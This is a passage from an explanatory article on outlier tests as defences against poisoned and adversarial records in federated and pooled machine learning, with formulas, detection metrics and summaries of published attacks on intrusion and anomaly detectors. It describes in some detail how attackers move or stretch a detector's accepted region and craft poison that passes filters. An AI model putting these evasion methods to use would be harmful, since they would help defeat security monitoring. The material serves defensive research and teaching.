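# Detecting adversarial and poisoned records with outlier tests in jointly trained machine learning systems

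## How parties share a model, and how an outlier test judges a record

Machine learning models that score people or events learn from records. A record is one row of data about one person, event or moment. A loan applicant's record might have columns for income, debts and years at the current address. Organisations with too few rows or columns to train a good model alone often train one together, and some also score new cases together. Any of them can then submit a crafted record, which is a row altered on purpose to mislead the model.

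Operators commonly guard against this with an outlier test. The test scores each incoming record by its distance from reference data, which are records the operator assumes are honest, and rejects the record if the score passes a threshold. Statisticians used such rules to catch typing errors and bad readings from broken sensors long before anyone applied them to attackers. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker chooses the values and may know the rule.

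A bank and a payments company might score loan applicants together. The bank knows incomes, debts and who repaid earlier loans. The payments company knows how much applicants spend through its service each month. Similar commercial arrangements exist. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, report that the Chinese bank WeBank builds financial risk models for its business customers with an invoice agency. How much an outlier test can help such a pair depends first on which numbers reach the party that runs it.

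### Who sees which data

The simplest arrangement is a pool, in which the payments company sends its data to the bank and the bank trains on whole records containing both companies' columns. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) call this the conventional method in *Federated Machine Learning* and explain that companies avoid it because they compete with one another and because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the transfer. A pool is the best case for outlier testing because every test described below can run on the whole record.

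Yang and colleagues classify the alternatives by how the data are divided among the parties. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold different records with the same columns, as two regional banks with separate customers would. The payments company would fit this pattern if it also made loans and kept the same columns about its own borrowers. Each company trains on its own records and sends a server only a model update, meaning its model's new parameters or the gradients (the directions in which training would shift those parameters). The server combines the updates and sends the result back. Because it never receives a record, any test it runs has to work on updates. But when scoring applications, each company uses the finished model by itself, so a crafted application arrives whole at one company, which can test all of it.

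Vertical federated learning splits the table the other way: both companies hold data about the same applicants, but in different columns. The companies first find the applicants they have in common with a cryptographic matching protocol that does not disclose the rest of their customer lists. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, write the remainder as two formulas. Party $k$ feeds its columns $x_k$ into its own part of the model and obtains an embedding, a vector that it sends on in place of the columns:

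$$h_k = F_k(x_k;\theta_k)$$

The label holder, the party that owns the labels, then combines the embeddings into a prediction, $\hat y = G(h_1,\dots,h_K;\theta_G)$. Here the label holder is the bank, which knows who repaid. Most papers call the label holder the "active party" and a feature party, such as the payments company, a "passive party". During training, the bank compares $\hat y$ with the true label and sends each party the gradient for that party's embedding. Each party then uses its gradient to adjust its own part of the model.

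The bank therefore sees its own columns, the labels and every embedding, but not the payments company's raw columns. The payments company sees its own columns, its own embedding and the gradients that come back. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, point out that the label holder has a possible defence because it alone can check whether the embeddings from different parties fit together. They add that a dishonest feature party can send any vector it likes, including one that no real applicant's data would produce, so it is not constrained by which raw values are plausible. They also note that every party has to take part in every prediction, so the label holder cannot simply expel a suspect and would typically have to rebuild the system from scratch. Liu and colleagues describe protocols in which the parties encrypt their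 embeddings before sending them. A bank that receives only ciphertext cannot measure the distances between embeddings in the ordinary way.

In the last arrangement, secret sharing, only a record's original owner ever sees it. The owner splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to each of several servers. With two servers, a monthly income of 3,000 might become 41,877 for the first and −38,877 for the second. The pieces add up to the income, but neither server can work out the income from its own piece. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around a large number, so that a single piece carries no information about the income. The servers then train the model by exchanging messages about the pieces, a technique called secure multi-party computation.

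| Arrangement | The bank sees | The payments company sees | Others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool hosted by the bank | Whole records from both | What it sent | Nothing |
| Horizontal federated learning | Its own whole records, the shared model | Its own whole records, the shared model | The server: updates only |
| Vertical federated learning | Its own columns, labels, all embeddings unless encrypted | Its own columns, its own embedding, gradients | Nothing, unless a third party handles encryption |
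| Secret-shared data | Its own data, the agreed output | Its own data, the agreed output | The servers: random-looking pieces |

This kind of privacy also protects the data of a participant who lies. Yang and colleagues state the usual security assumption for vertical systems, which is that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn more than they should. This assumption does not cover a participant who submits false data. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) measured the effect of such data on secret-shared training. An attacker who controlled one of 20 data owners planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The backdoor worked in 100% of attempts. Another attack, aimed at a few particular records, succeeded more than 83% of the time. Neither attack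 was visible in the usual accuracy figures.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) observe in *UTrace* that the standard methods for cleaning data before training do not carry over directly to data nobody may look at. Their system acts after training. When the finished model makes a suspicious mistake, it ranks the data owners by how strongly their records pushed the model towards that mistake. Chaudhari and colleagues have each owner train a separate model. They then discard the models that do badly on validation data and let the rest vote, so one owner's poisoned records spoil at most one vote.

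Some testing of hidden data is still possible. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic exchanges that let one party convince another that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. The payments company could prove that every age lies in a permitted range, or that the mean and variance of a column match a published standard. Each company must lock in its data before the others announce the tests, so it cannot tune its rows to pass. Each test still reveals one bit, namely whether the data passed. Before *HOLMES*, according to slides from Chang and colleagues' talk, the only technique against malicious inputs in this setting was range checks, which catch values such as an age below 0 or above 120.

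Means, variances and ranges are marginal statistics, meaning that each summarises a single column. They take little computation to prove and are easy to satisfy. Suppose the payments company submits 10,000 records and raises one column by two standard deviations in 50 of them. The column's mean moves by 0.01 standard deviations, which is no more than the ordinary sampling error of a mean over 10,000 records. Chang and colleagues therefore also test columns jointly, by comparing a histogram over several columns with a desired one. A full histogram grows quickly as columns are added, with five columns of ten possible values each making 100,000 cells, so they compress it to keep the computation manageable.

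### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by stage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training records so that the model learns something false. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a record that the trained model is about to score. Here, a crafted record is *poisoned* if it enters the training data and *adversarial* if someone submits it for scoring. Backdoors need both stages, according to NIST, because the attacker has to place the pattern in the training data and present it again during scoring. Vertical federated learning suits backdoors because the payments company takes part in both stages.

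What a test can achieve also depends on the stage at which it runs. A test on training data can run slowly and examine thousands of records together, but if it misses a group of poisoned records, they affect every later prediction. At scoring time, the bank has only one application to examine, and the applicant is waiting for an answer.

For the scoring stage, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give the standard definition. An adversarial record is $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is a real record and $\delta$ a change that makes the classifier $f$ give the wrong label. Many attacks look for the change that raises the model's error most while keeping it small:

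$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $L$ measures the model's error and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, which limits the distance between the crafted record and the *original* one. An outlier test instead measures the distance between the crafted record and the *reference data*. An attacker who ignores the test may pass it by luck, if the changes are small and in directions that barely raise the outlier score, or may fail it by a wide margin. Rejecting such records shows little more than that the attacker ignored the test.

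An informed attacker knows the test or has estimated it, and puts it into the problem. If $s$ is the test's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

Every record that satisfies this constraint passes the outlier test by definition, but may not fool the model. A defence succeeds against an informed attacker when few of the records that pass also fool the model, or when those records are too hard to find. Researchers call attacks that take the defence into account adaptive attacks.

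NIST classifies attackers by how much they know, from white-box (full knowledge of the model and its training data) through grey-box to black-box (little or no knowledge), and places adaptive attacks under white-box. But knowing the model is separate from knowing the test. A payments company that doesn't know how the bank's part of the model works might still guess, correctly, that the bank throws out anything beyond three standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that attackers know too much. They argue that a feature party in a real vertical system need not know what the model predicts or even how many classes it distinguishes, and they find that none of the published backdoor attacks they reviewed is feasible without that knowledge.

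### How the standard tests compute a score

Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the reference records, each with $d$ columns, let $\mu$ be their mean, and let $x$ be the incoming record. Each test computes a score $s(x)$ and rejects $x$ if $s(x)>\tau$, except the kernel density estimate, for which low values are suspicious. Operators often set $\tau$ by scoring held-out honest records and taking, for example, the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of honest records will fail.

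The simplest test looks at one column at a time. The z-score of column $j$ is

$$z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

with $\sigma_j$ the column's standard deviation, and a common rule rejects the record if any $|z_j|$ exceeds 3. In a normally distributed column 0.27% of honest values lie that far out. The errors add up across columns: with 20 independent ones, about 5.3% of honest records fail somewhere.

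A centroid test scores a record by its straight-line distance from the mean across all columns, $s(x)=\|x-\mu\|$. If records have labels, the test can use the mean of each class instead, such as the average of applicants who repaid. The distance weighs every direction equally, so it works well when the data form a round cloud but poorly when the cloud is long and thin.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for the shape of the cloud. With $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the reference data (how much each column varies, and how the columns vary together), its square is

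$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

A deviation of a given size adds more to $D^2$ in directions where honest records vary less. If the reference data follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and the threshold can be read from a table. For two columns, 99% of honest records then have $D^2$ below 9.21. Real loan data are rarely normal, so the share of honest records that the test rejects can differ considerably from the nominal 1%.

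A single mean describes data badly when they fall into several groups. Salaried and self-employed applicants may form two clouds, with the overall mean in the empty space between them, and a record in the gap would then look perfectly central. Tests based on neighbours avoid this. The k-nearest-neighbour distance is

$$s(x)=\|x-r_{(k)}(x)\|$$

where $r_{(k)}(x)$ is the $k$-th closest reference record to $x$. Its weakness is that it applies one yardstick everywhere, although honest records may crowd together in one region and lie far apart in another.

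The local outlier factor compares a record's surroundings with those of its neighbours. It starts from a smoothed distance, $\text{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{\text{dist}_k(o),\,\|x-o\|\}$, where $\text{dist}_k(o)$ is the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. Averaging this over the $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$ and inverting gives a local density:

$$\text{lrd}_k(x)=\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\text{reach}_k(x,o)\Big)^{-1}$$

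The score is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the record:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)}$$

A value near 1 means that the area around the record is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. Suppose salaried applicants lie about 0.1 apart and self-employed ones about 1 apart. A new record at distance 1 from the salaried group scores roughly 10, while one at the same distance from the self-employed group scores roughly 1. The k-nearest-neighbour distance would give both records the same score.

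A kernel density estimate measures how common records like $x$ are. It places a small bump on every reference record and adds up the heights at $x$:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n\,h^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\Big(\frac{x-r_i}{h}\Big)$$

$K$ is usually the bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. The test rejects records whose estimated density is too *low*. Narrow bumps make every new applicant look strange, while wide ones blur the gaps where a crafted record might sit. A usable estimate needs steeply more reference records as the number of columns grows.

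An isolation forest contains many trees, each of which splits reference records at random values of randomly chosen columns until every record is alone. A record separated after unusually few splits gets a high outlier score, since records close to many others take more splits to separate.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. After training on reference data, it tends to rebuild similar records well and dissimilar ones badly, so the test uses the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ as its score.

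All of these judge one record at a time, and a batch can be odd even though every row in it is ordinary. Fifty near-identical applications, each typical of an honest borrower, would pass them all. Maximum mean discrepancy compares a whole batch $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with the reference data by means of a similarity function $k(a,b)$, often a bell curve of the distance between $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(R,R)-2\,\bar k(X,R)$$

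Here $X$ is the batch, $R$ is the reference data, and $\bar k(A,B)$ is the average of $k(a,b)$ over all pairs with $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$. The first two terms measure how similar the records are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To find a threshold, the operator shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random many times, and notes how large the value becomes by chance. The operator can learn from the test that the batch differs, but not which rows cause the difference.

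### Two columns that belong to two companies

Suppose the bank's column is monthly income and the payments company's column is monthly spending. Each company has standardised its column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The columns have a correlation of 0.9, so people who earn more usually spend more. Two applications arrive, the first at $(2, 2)$, with high income and high spending, and the second at $(2, -2)$, with high income and very low spending.

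A three-standard-deviation check on each column passes both, since no value exceeds 2 in size. The distance to the centroid does not separate them either, because it is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$ in both cases. For two standardised columns with correlation $\rho$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2=\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ the denominator is 0.19. The first record gives $(4-7.2+4)/0.19\approx 4.2$ and the second gives $(4+7.2+4)/0.19=80$. The 99% threshold is 9.21, so the first record passes and the second fails. If the data are normal, about 12% of honest applicants lie further out than the first record and practically none lie further out than the second.

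Rewriting the formula shows where the 80 comes from:

$$D^2=a^2+\frac{(b-\rho a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The first term depends only on the bank's column and equals 4 for both applicants. The second term compares actual spending with the spending predicted from income, $0.9\times 2=1.8$, and adds 0.2 for the first applicant and 76 for the second. Nearly all the evidence against the second record therefore comes from the mismatch between the columns. Neither company can see this mismatch alone, because the bank sees only an income of 2 and the payments company sees only spending of −2, and both values are unremarkable.

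If the records were pooled, the bank could calculate the 80 directly. In a vertical system, it has only the income and an embedding of the spending. A joint test then depends on how much information about the spending the embedding preserves and whether the payments company computed it honestly. The proofs of Chang and colleagues are fast largely because each covers data that one party holds. A correlation between two companies' columns would lack that advantage, because the companies would have to compute it together under encryption or secret sharing.

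An informed attacker can still falsify a record within limits and pass a joint test. Suppose the payments company is dishonest and the applicant's income is fixed at 2. Under the separate checks, the company can report any spending between −3 and 3. Under the Mahalanobis test, the second term can be at most $9.21-4=5.21$, which limits spending to between about 0.8 and 2.8. This shrinks the attacker's range from six units to about two, but the attack still works if the model's decision changes within that range.

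### Counting what a test catches

A test that rejects records makes two kinds of mistake: it can let a crafted record through, and it can turn away an honest applicant. Let $TP$ be the number of crafted records it rejects, $FN$ the crafted records it misses, $FP$ the honest records it rejects and $TN$ the honest records it accepts. The usual measures are

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

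The detection rate is the share of crafted records that the test catches; many papers call it recall or true positive rate. Precision is the share of rejected records that really are crafted. F1 combines the two into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}}$$

All of these change with the threshold. ROC-AUC does not depend on a single threshold because it is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen crafted record scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

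Suppose the bank receives 100,000 records, of which 100 are crafted, and its test has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test catches 80 crafted records but also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 1.6% of the 5,075 rejected records are crafted, and F1 is 0.03. A clerk reviewing the rejected records would read more than 60 for each crafted one. For even half of them to be crafted at the same detection rate, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, about sixty times lower.

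Laboratory figures can hide this problem. On 100 crafted and 100 honest records, the same test catches 80 crafted records and wrongly rejects 5 honest ones, which gives a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. Only the mix of records has changed. ROC-AUC does not depend on the mix, so it can be high even when most of the rejected records are honest. Small proportions of crafted records are also realistic for poisoning. Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks can succeed with control of less than 1% of the training data. They look for high detection at low false-alarm rates because a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner.

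Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. Where a test is in place, the attempts it rejects count as failures. If the bank's test rejects 80 of 100 crafted applications and the model approves 15 of the other 20, the attack success rate is 15%. Excluding the rejected attempts would give 75%.

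## A network intrusion detector that retrains on the traffic it checks

Network traffic changes with the time of day and the software people run, so an outlier test built from last month's traffic slowly goes out of date. Operators of intrusion detectors therefore often let the test keep learning from the traffic it accepts, which means that anyone who can send the server a request can supply some of the reference data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far an attacker can exploit this. The detector receives every request whole, as it would with pooled data, so no columns are hidden from it.

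The attacker wants the server to accept an exploit, a sequence of bytes that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code. The exploit starts outside the region that the test accepts, so the attacker first sends crafted requests that pass the test and enter its reference data. The attacker sends the exploit only once these requests have moved the accepted region far enough to include it. The early requests are poisoned records and the exploit is an adversarial one. Kloft and Laskov assume an informed attacker who also knows the detector's current state, because someone who can listen to the same server's traffic has nearly the same data as the detector. The attacker can add points to the reference data but cannot change those already stored.

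### How accepted requests move the centre

The detector is a centroid test that accepts a request $x$ if it lies within a distance $r$ of the mean $c$ of $n$ stored requests. It adds each accepted request to the stored points and recalculates the mean, while rejected requests have no effect. The threshold $r$ stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and a threshold that adjusted itself would give the attacker a second target.

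If the detector stores a fixed number of points, each arrival must displace something. It can drop the oldest point, a random point or the point nearest to the new arrival. Under a fourth rule, called average-out, it removes one point's worth of the current mean, so it needs to remember only the centre:

$$c_{i+1}=c_i+\frac{1}{n}(x_i-c_i)$$

An accepted request lies at most $r$ from the centre, so it moves the centre by at most $r/n$. To move the centre as far as possible toward the exploit, the attacker places each request on the boundary, at $x_i=c_i+r\,a$, where $a$ is the direction from the original centre to the exploit. The boundary moves with the centre, so the next request can lie slightly further out. After $i$ requests the centre has moved $i/n$ radii, and every request has passed the test. With 1,000 stored points and an exploit that requires a five-radius shift, the attacker needs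 5,000 accepted requests.

A detector that never drops a point is harder to move because each new request is a smaller part of the total. The steps shrink in proportion to $1/(n+i)$, and their sum, measured in radii, satisfies

$$D_i\le\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\ge n\,(e^{D_i}-1)$$

To cover the same five radii, the attacker now needs at least 1,000 × (148.4 − 1), or about 147,000, requests. The first radius takes about 1,700 and the fifth about 94,000. Nelson and Joseph published this exponential result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov object that a detector with such a long memory can hardly follow legitimate changes in traffic, and following those changes was the reason for letting it learn.

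Under the other rules for dropping points, the number of crafted points the attacker needs does not grow exponentially either. Dropping a random point has the same effect on average as average-out. Dropping the oldest point also allows linear progress, because the attacker knows in advance which point will go. If the nearest point is dropped, a crafted request would tend to replace an earlier crafted one and gain little unless the attacker chooses its position carefully. To do so, the attacker finds, for each stored point, the place inside the accepted region that is still closest to that point but lies as far as possible in the desired direction, and then uses the best of these places. In simulations of this attack with 100 stored points and 500 crafted ones, the centre again moved in proportion to the number of crafted points.

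The speed of the attack depended on the number of columns. With two columns, the nearest-out rule held the attacker back about as well as keeping every point. With 100 columns, it did worse than average-out. Kloft and Laskov (2010), an earlier version of the paper, gives a rough explanation based on volumes. If $n$ stored points share a sphere of radius $r$ evenly in $d$ dimensions, each occupies a region of radius about $r\,n^{-1/d}$. For 100 points, that is a tenth of $r$ in two dimensions but 95% of $r$ in 100 dimensions, so in 100 dimensions a crafted point can lie almost a distance $r$ from the point it displaces.

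### Attacks on recorded web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tried the attack on web requests recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They used 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as honest data and took 69 attack instances, covering 20 exploits, from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. Without poisoning, the test separated exploits from honest requests well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.987 over false-alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

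They then stored 250 honest requests, set the radius for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and let the attacker send all further traffic under the nearest-out rule. The attack succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored points (5 to about 88 requests), depending on the exploit. The 2010 version gives a range of 0 to 35%. Most points in this space do not correspond to any real string of bytes, so Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of honest requests, and suggested hiding the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. The approximation roughly halved the attack's speed compared with the average-out formula. It can also make requests unusually long, which a separate check on length might detect.

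So few requests were enough because the exploits lay close to the accepted region. The nearest was 0.058 radii beyond the boundary and the furthest 0.179. At such distances the logarithm is almost a straight line, so keeping all the data hardly slows the attack. With 1,000 stored points, a shift of 0.18 radii takes 180 requests with a fixed window and 197 with unlimited memory. The contrast between 5,000 and 147,000 requests applies only to a target much further away than any exploit in the experiment. The exploits were also old, several of them written for versions 4.0 and 5.0 of Microsoft's IIS web server, so the distances may not hold for current attacks.

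### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

On a busy server, honest requests keep arriving between the crafted ones and pull the centre back. Suppose a share $\nu$ of the requests is crafted and honest requests average out at the original centre. Under the average-out rule, the expected displacement in radii then follows

$$E(D_{i+1})=\Big(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\Big)E(D_i)+\frac{\nu}{n}$$

The forward push is always $\nu/n$, while the pull backwards grows with the distance already covered. The two balance at

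$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov therefore regard this limit as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential effort needed to attack a detector with unlimited memory. A larger window slows the attack and reduces random variation around the limit, but does not change the limit.

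| Shift needed, in radii | Requests needed, window of 1,000, attacker sends everything | Same, all points kept | Share of traffic needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 (nearest exploit) | 58 | 60 | 5.5% |
| 0.18 (furthest exploit) | 180 | 197 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 147,000 | 83% |

In simulated attacks on the recorded traffic, the share an attacker needed was close to these limits. For the furthest exploit, the formula gives a critical share of 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, the formula gives 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

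How hard it is to supply such a share depends on the site's traffic. The limit $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of crafted requests per honest one. For the nearest exploit, an attacker would need to send somewhat more than 58 crafted requests a day to a server that receives 1,000 honest ones, which is easy, but about 580,000 to a server that receives ten million. Organisations that pool records are more vulnerable than a busy website. If a bank and a payments company each supply half the records for a test of this kind, either can shift the centre by a full radius.

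The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. In reality, as the centre moves, honest requests on the far side begin to fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted traffic rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of honest requests, it stops the update and returns to a safe earlier state. The expected displacement then stays below

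$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. In their experiments, a cap of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation. They suggest holding new traffic back from training, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

To measure false alarms, the operator needs requests known to be honest. Kloft and Laskov set aside 500 for this purpose, so the detector meets the 0.5% cap if it rejects two of them but exceeds it if it rejects three. A real system would need a larger set, and would need to renew it as traffic changes without letting the attacker contribute to it.

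### Gradual poisoning of a backbone detector

A few years earlier, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of a different kind of detector, which monitors traffic volumes across a whole network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the volumes on all the links vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a new measurement lies outside them.

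The attacker plans to flood one route through the network later. While the detector is learning, the attacker adds irregular junk traffic, called chaff, to that route. This increases the variance on the route's links, so PCA turns one of the directions it treats as normal towards them. Much of the later flood then lies in a direction that the detector treats as normal. This attack stretches the accepted region in a chosen direction, rather than moving its middle as Kloft and Laskov's attacker does.

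The group tested the idea on measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. Adding 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. An attacker can also spread the chaff over several weekly retraining rounds, starting with very little and adding more each week. Each retrained detector tolerates slightly more than the one before. The researchers called this the boiling frog strategy and found that it needs much less chaff but takes moderately longer.

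Their defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces PCA with a more robust way of estimating the normal directions. Variance squares each deviation, so a few intervals with heavy chaff can inflate it greatly, and robust estimators limit the influence of such intervals. ANTIDOTE resisted poisoning and produced far fewer false alarms than PCA on poisoned data. It is less clear how much the same idea would help Kloft and Laskov's detector, because that detector already limits the influence of any single request by discarding everything beyond $r$, and the attack succeeds through many small steps.

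The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* extends the count of poisoned points to other detectors, including the local outlier factor. It estimates the fewest points an attacker should expect to need and checks the estimates against standard test data.

### Freezing the test on clean data

An operator can avoid all of these attacks on the test by building it once from clean data and never updating it. But if the model behind the test is still learning, an attacker can poison the model with records that the frozen test accepts. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines when this poisoning works, assuming that the defender builds the test from a clean initial data set and that the attacker has full knowledge of the test.

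Their model is a logistic regression classifier that updates its parameters $\theta$ after each accepted record. For a record $x$ with label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t^{\top}x)}$$

Each record therefore pushes the parameters in the direction $yx$, and the attacker's chances depend on which directions the filter allows. A filter that only limits the length of $x$ allows every direction, so the attacker can move the parameters straight toward any chosen target $\theta^*$. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

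A centroid filter that uses class means can be just as weak. If its threshold is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer class mean, it accepts short vectors in every direction and the same attack works quickly. But if the threshold is tight and both class means lie on the wrong side for the attacker, every record the filter accepts pushes the model away from $\theta^*$, so the attack fails no matter how many poisoned records are added. A slab filter, which limits a record's position only along the line joining the two class means, can be weak or strong under similar conditions.

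Wang and colleagues tested these filters on tumour records, film reviews and two sets of small images. The slab filter did best, and could stay in its strong range while accepting 70 to 80% of honest records. Throwing away the other 20 to 30% may be tolerable in a training stream but would be far too much when the bank scores loan applicants.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream and tried to cause as many errors as possible. The slab filter was again the most effective, and the lowest error rates mostly came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the stream. The difficulty of the learning task also mattered. Honest records quickly undid the damage on the tumour data, which has nine columns, but on the film reviews, which have 100, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned records. The paper explains the difference with two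 constructed examples in which the filter checks only a record's length. In the first, the task has one column and each honest record is enough to learn the whole rule, so an attacker who adds one poisoned record for every ten honest ones can cause errors in at most 10% of predictions. In the second, the task has 10,000 columns and each honest record teaches the model about only one of them, so the same attacker can almost always make at least half of the first million predictions wrong.

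These attackers wanted to reverse the classifier's decisions or raise its overall error. Wang and colleagues left attacks on one particular record, such as a single exploit, for later work. They also drew the clean initial data and the honest part of the stream from the same data sets, so honest records never drifted and freezing the filter had no downside.

Drift can quickly raise the false-alarm rate of a test that isn't updated. If a three-standard-deviation check on one normally distributed column stays frozen at the original mean, the rate rises from 0.27% to 2.3% when the mean of honest traffic moves by one standard deviation, and to 16% when it moves by two. A centroid test with a window of 1,000 points would close about 63% of the gap between the old and new means after accepting 1,000 honest records. A test that had kept a million old points would need another million to close half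 of it. But an update rule that adapts quickly to honest drift also adapts quickly to an attacker's records, because it has no information about who sent them.

Some designs keep learning but try to filter their training data first. Kloft and Laskov discuss one that trains small models on earlier slices of traffic and uses them to clean the data for the next model. They point out that an attacker who knows the small models can craft requests that all of them accept.

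Many recent detectors add a further weakness by keeping a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they train on again at each update to avoid forgetting earlier patterns. A replay buffer can preserve the effect of poisoning after the attacker stops, whereas in Kloft and Laskov's fixed window honest traffic gradually erases it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corruption carries forward into later updates. *METANOIA* (2025) presents a detector that analyses records of what programs and files do on a computer and is built to cope with drift. The paper acknowledges that replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning. It identifies only one earlier detector of this type with an in-depth poisoning evaluation, which covered only software installation. *Online AutoML* (2026) likewise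 reports that there is little research on the poisoning of systems that select and retrain models on live data.

Direct comparisons of frozen and updated reference data are rare. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) includes one, in which a monitor with updated reference data missed most campaigns that grew slowly. Freezing the data restored some of the lost detection but made detection much worse in other weeks.

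## Filters on a pooled training set, and poison designed to pass them

A company that trains a spam classifier on emails from many contributors can test the whole pool before training on any of it. An attacker then has to submit all the poison at once and cannot shift the accepted region gradually, as an attacker could with the intrusion detector. But the company often has no reference data except the pool itself, so the poisoned records affect the means and distances that the outlier test uses to detect them.

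Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage poison can do if it has to pass a given filter, meaning an outlier test that deletes records before training. A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks that pass five common filters at once. Both papers study linear classifiers, which predict a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$. The main one is the support vector machine, which chooses $\theta$ to keep the average hinge loss small:

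$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta^{\top}x)$$

The loss from a misclassified record grows without limit the further the record lies from the decision boundary, while records classified correctly by a wide enough margin add nothing. A few extreme records can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

The two papers share four datasets. Enron contains 4,137 emails, each described by 5,116 word counts, and IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews, each described by 89,527 word counts. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, each with 784 pixels. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each reduced to 2,048 numbers by a neural network.

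### Five filters

The sphere filter is a centroid test with one mean per class. For a record with label $y$, let $\mu_y$ be the mean of its own class and $\mu_{-y}$ the mean of the other class. The sphere filter accepts the record if

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y$$

and the slab filter, which looks only along the line joining the two means, accepts it if

$$\big|(x-\mu_y)^{\top}(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big|\le s_y$$

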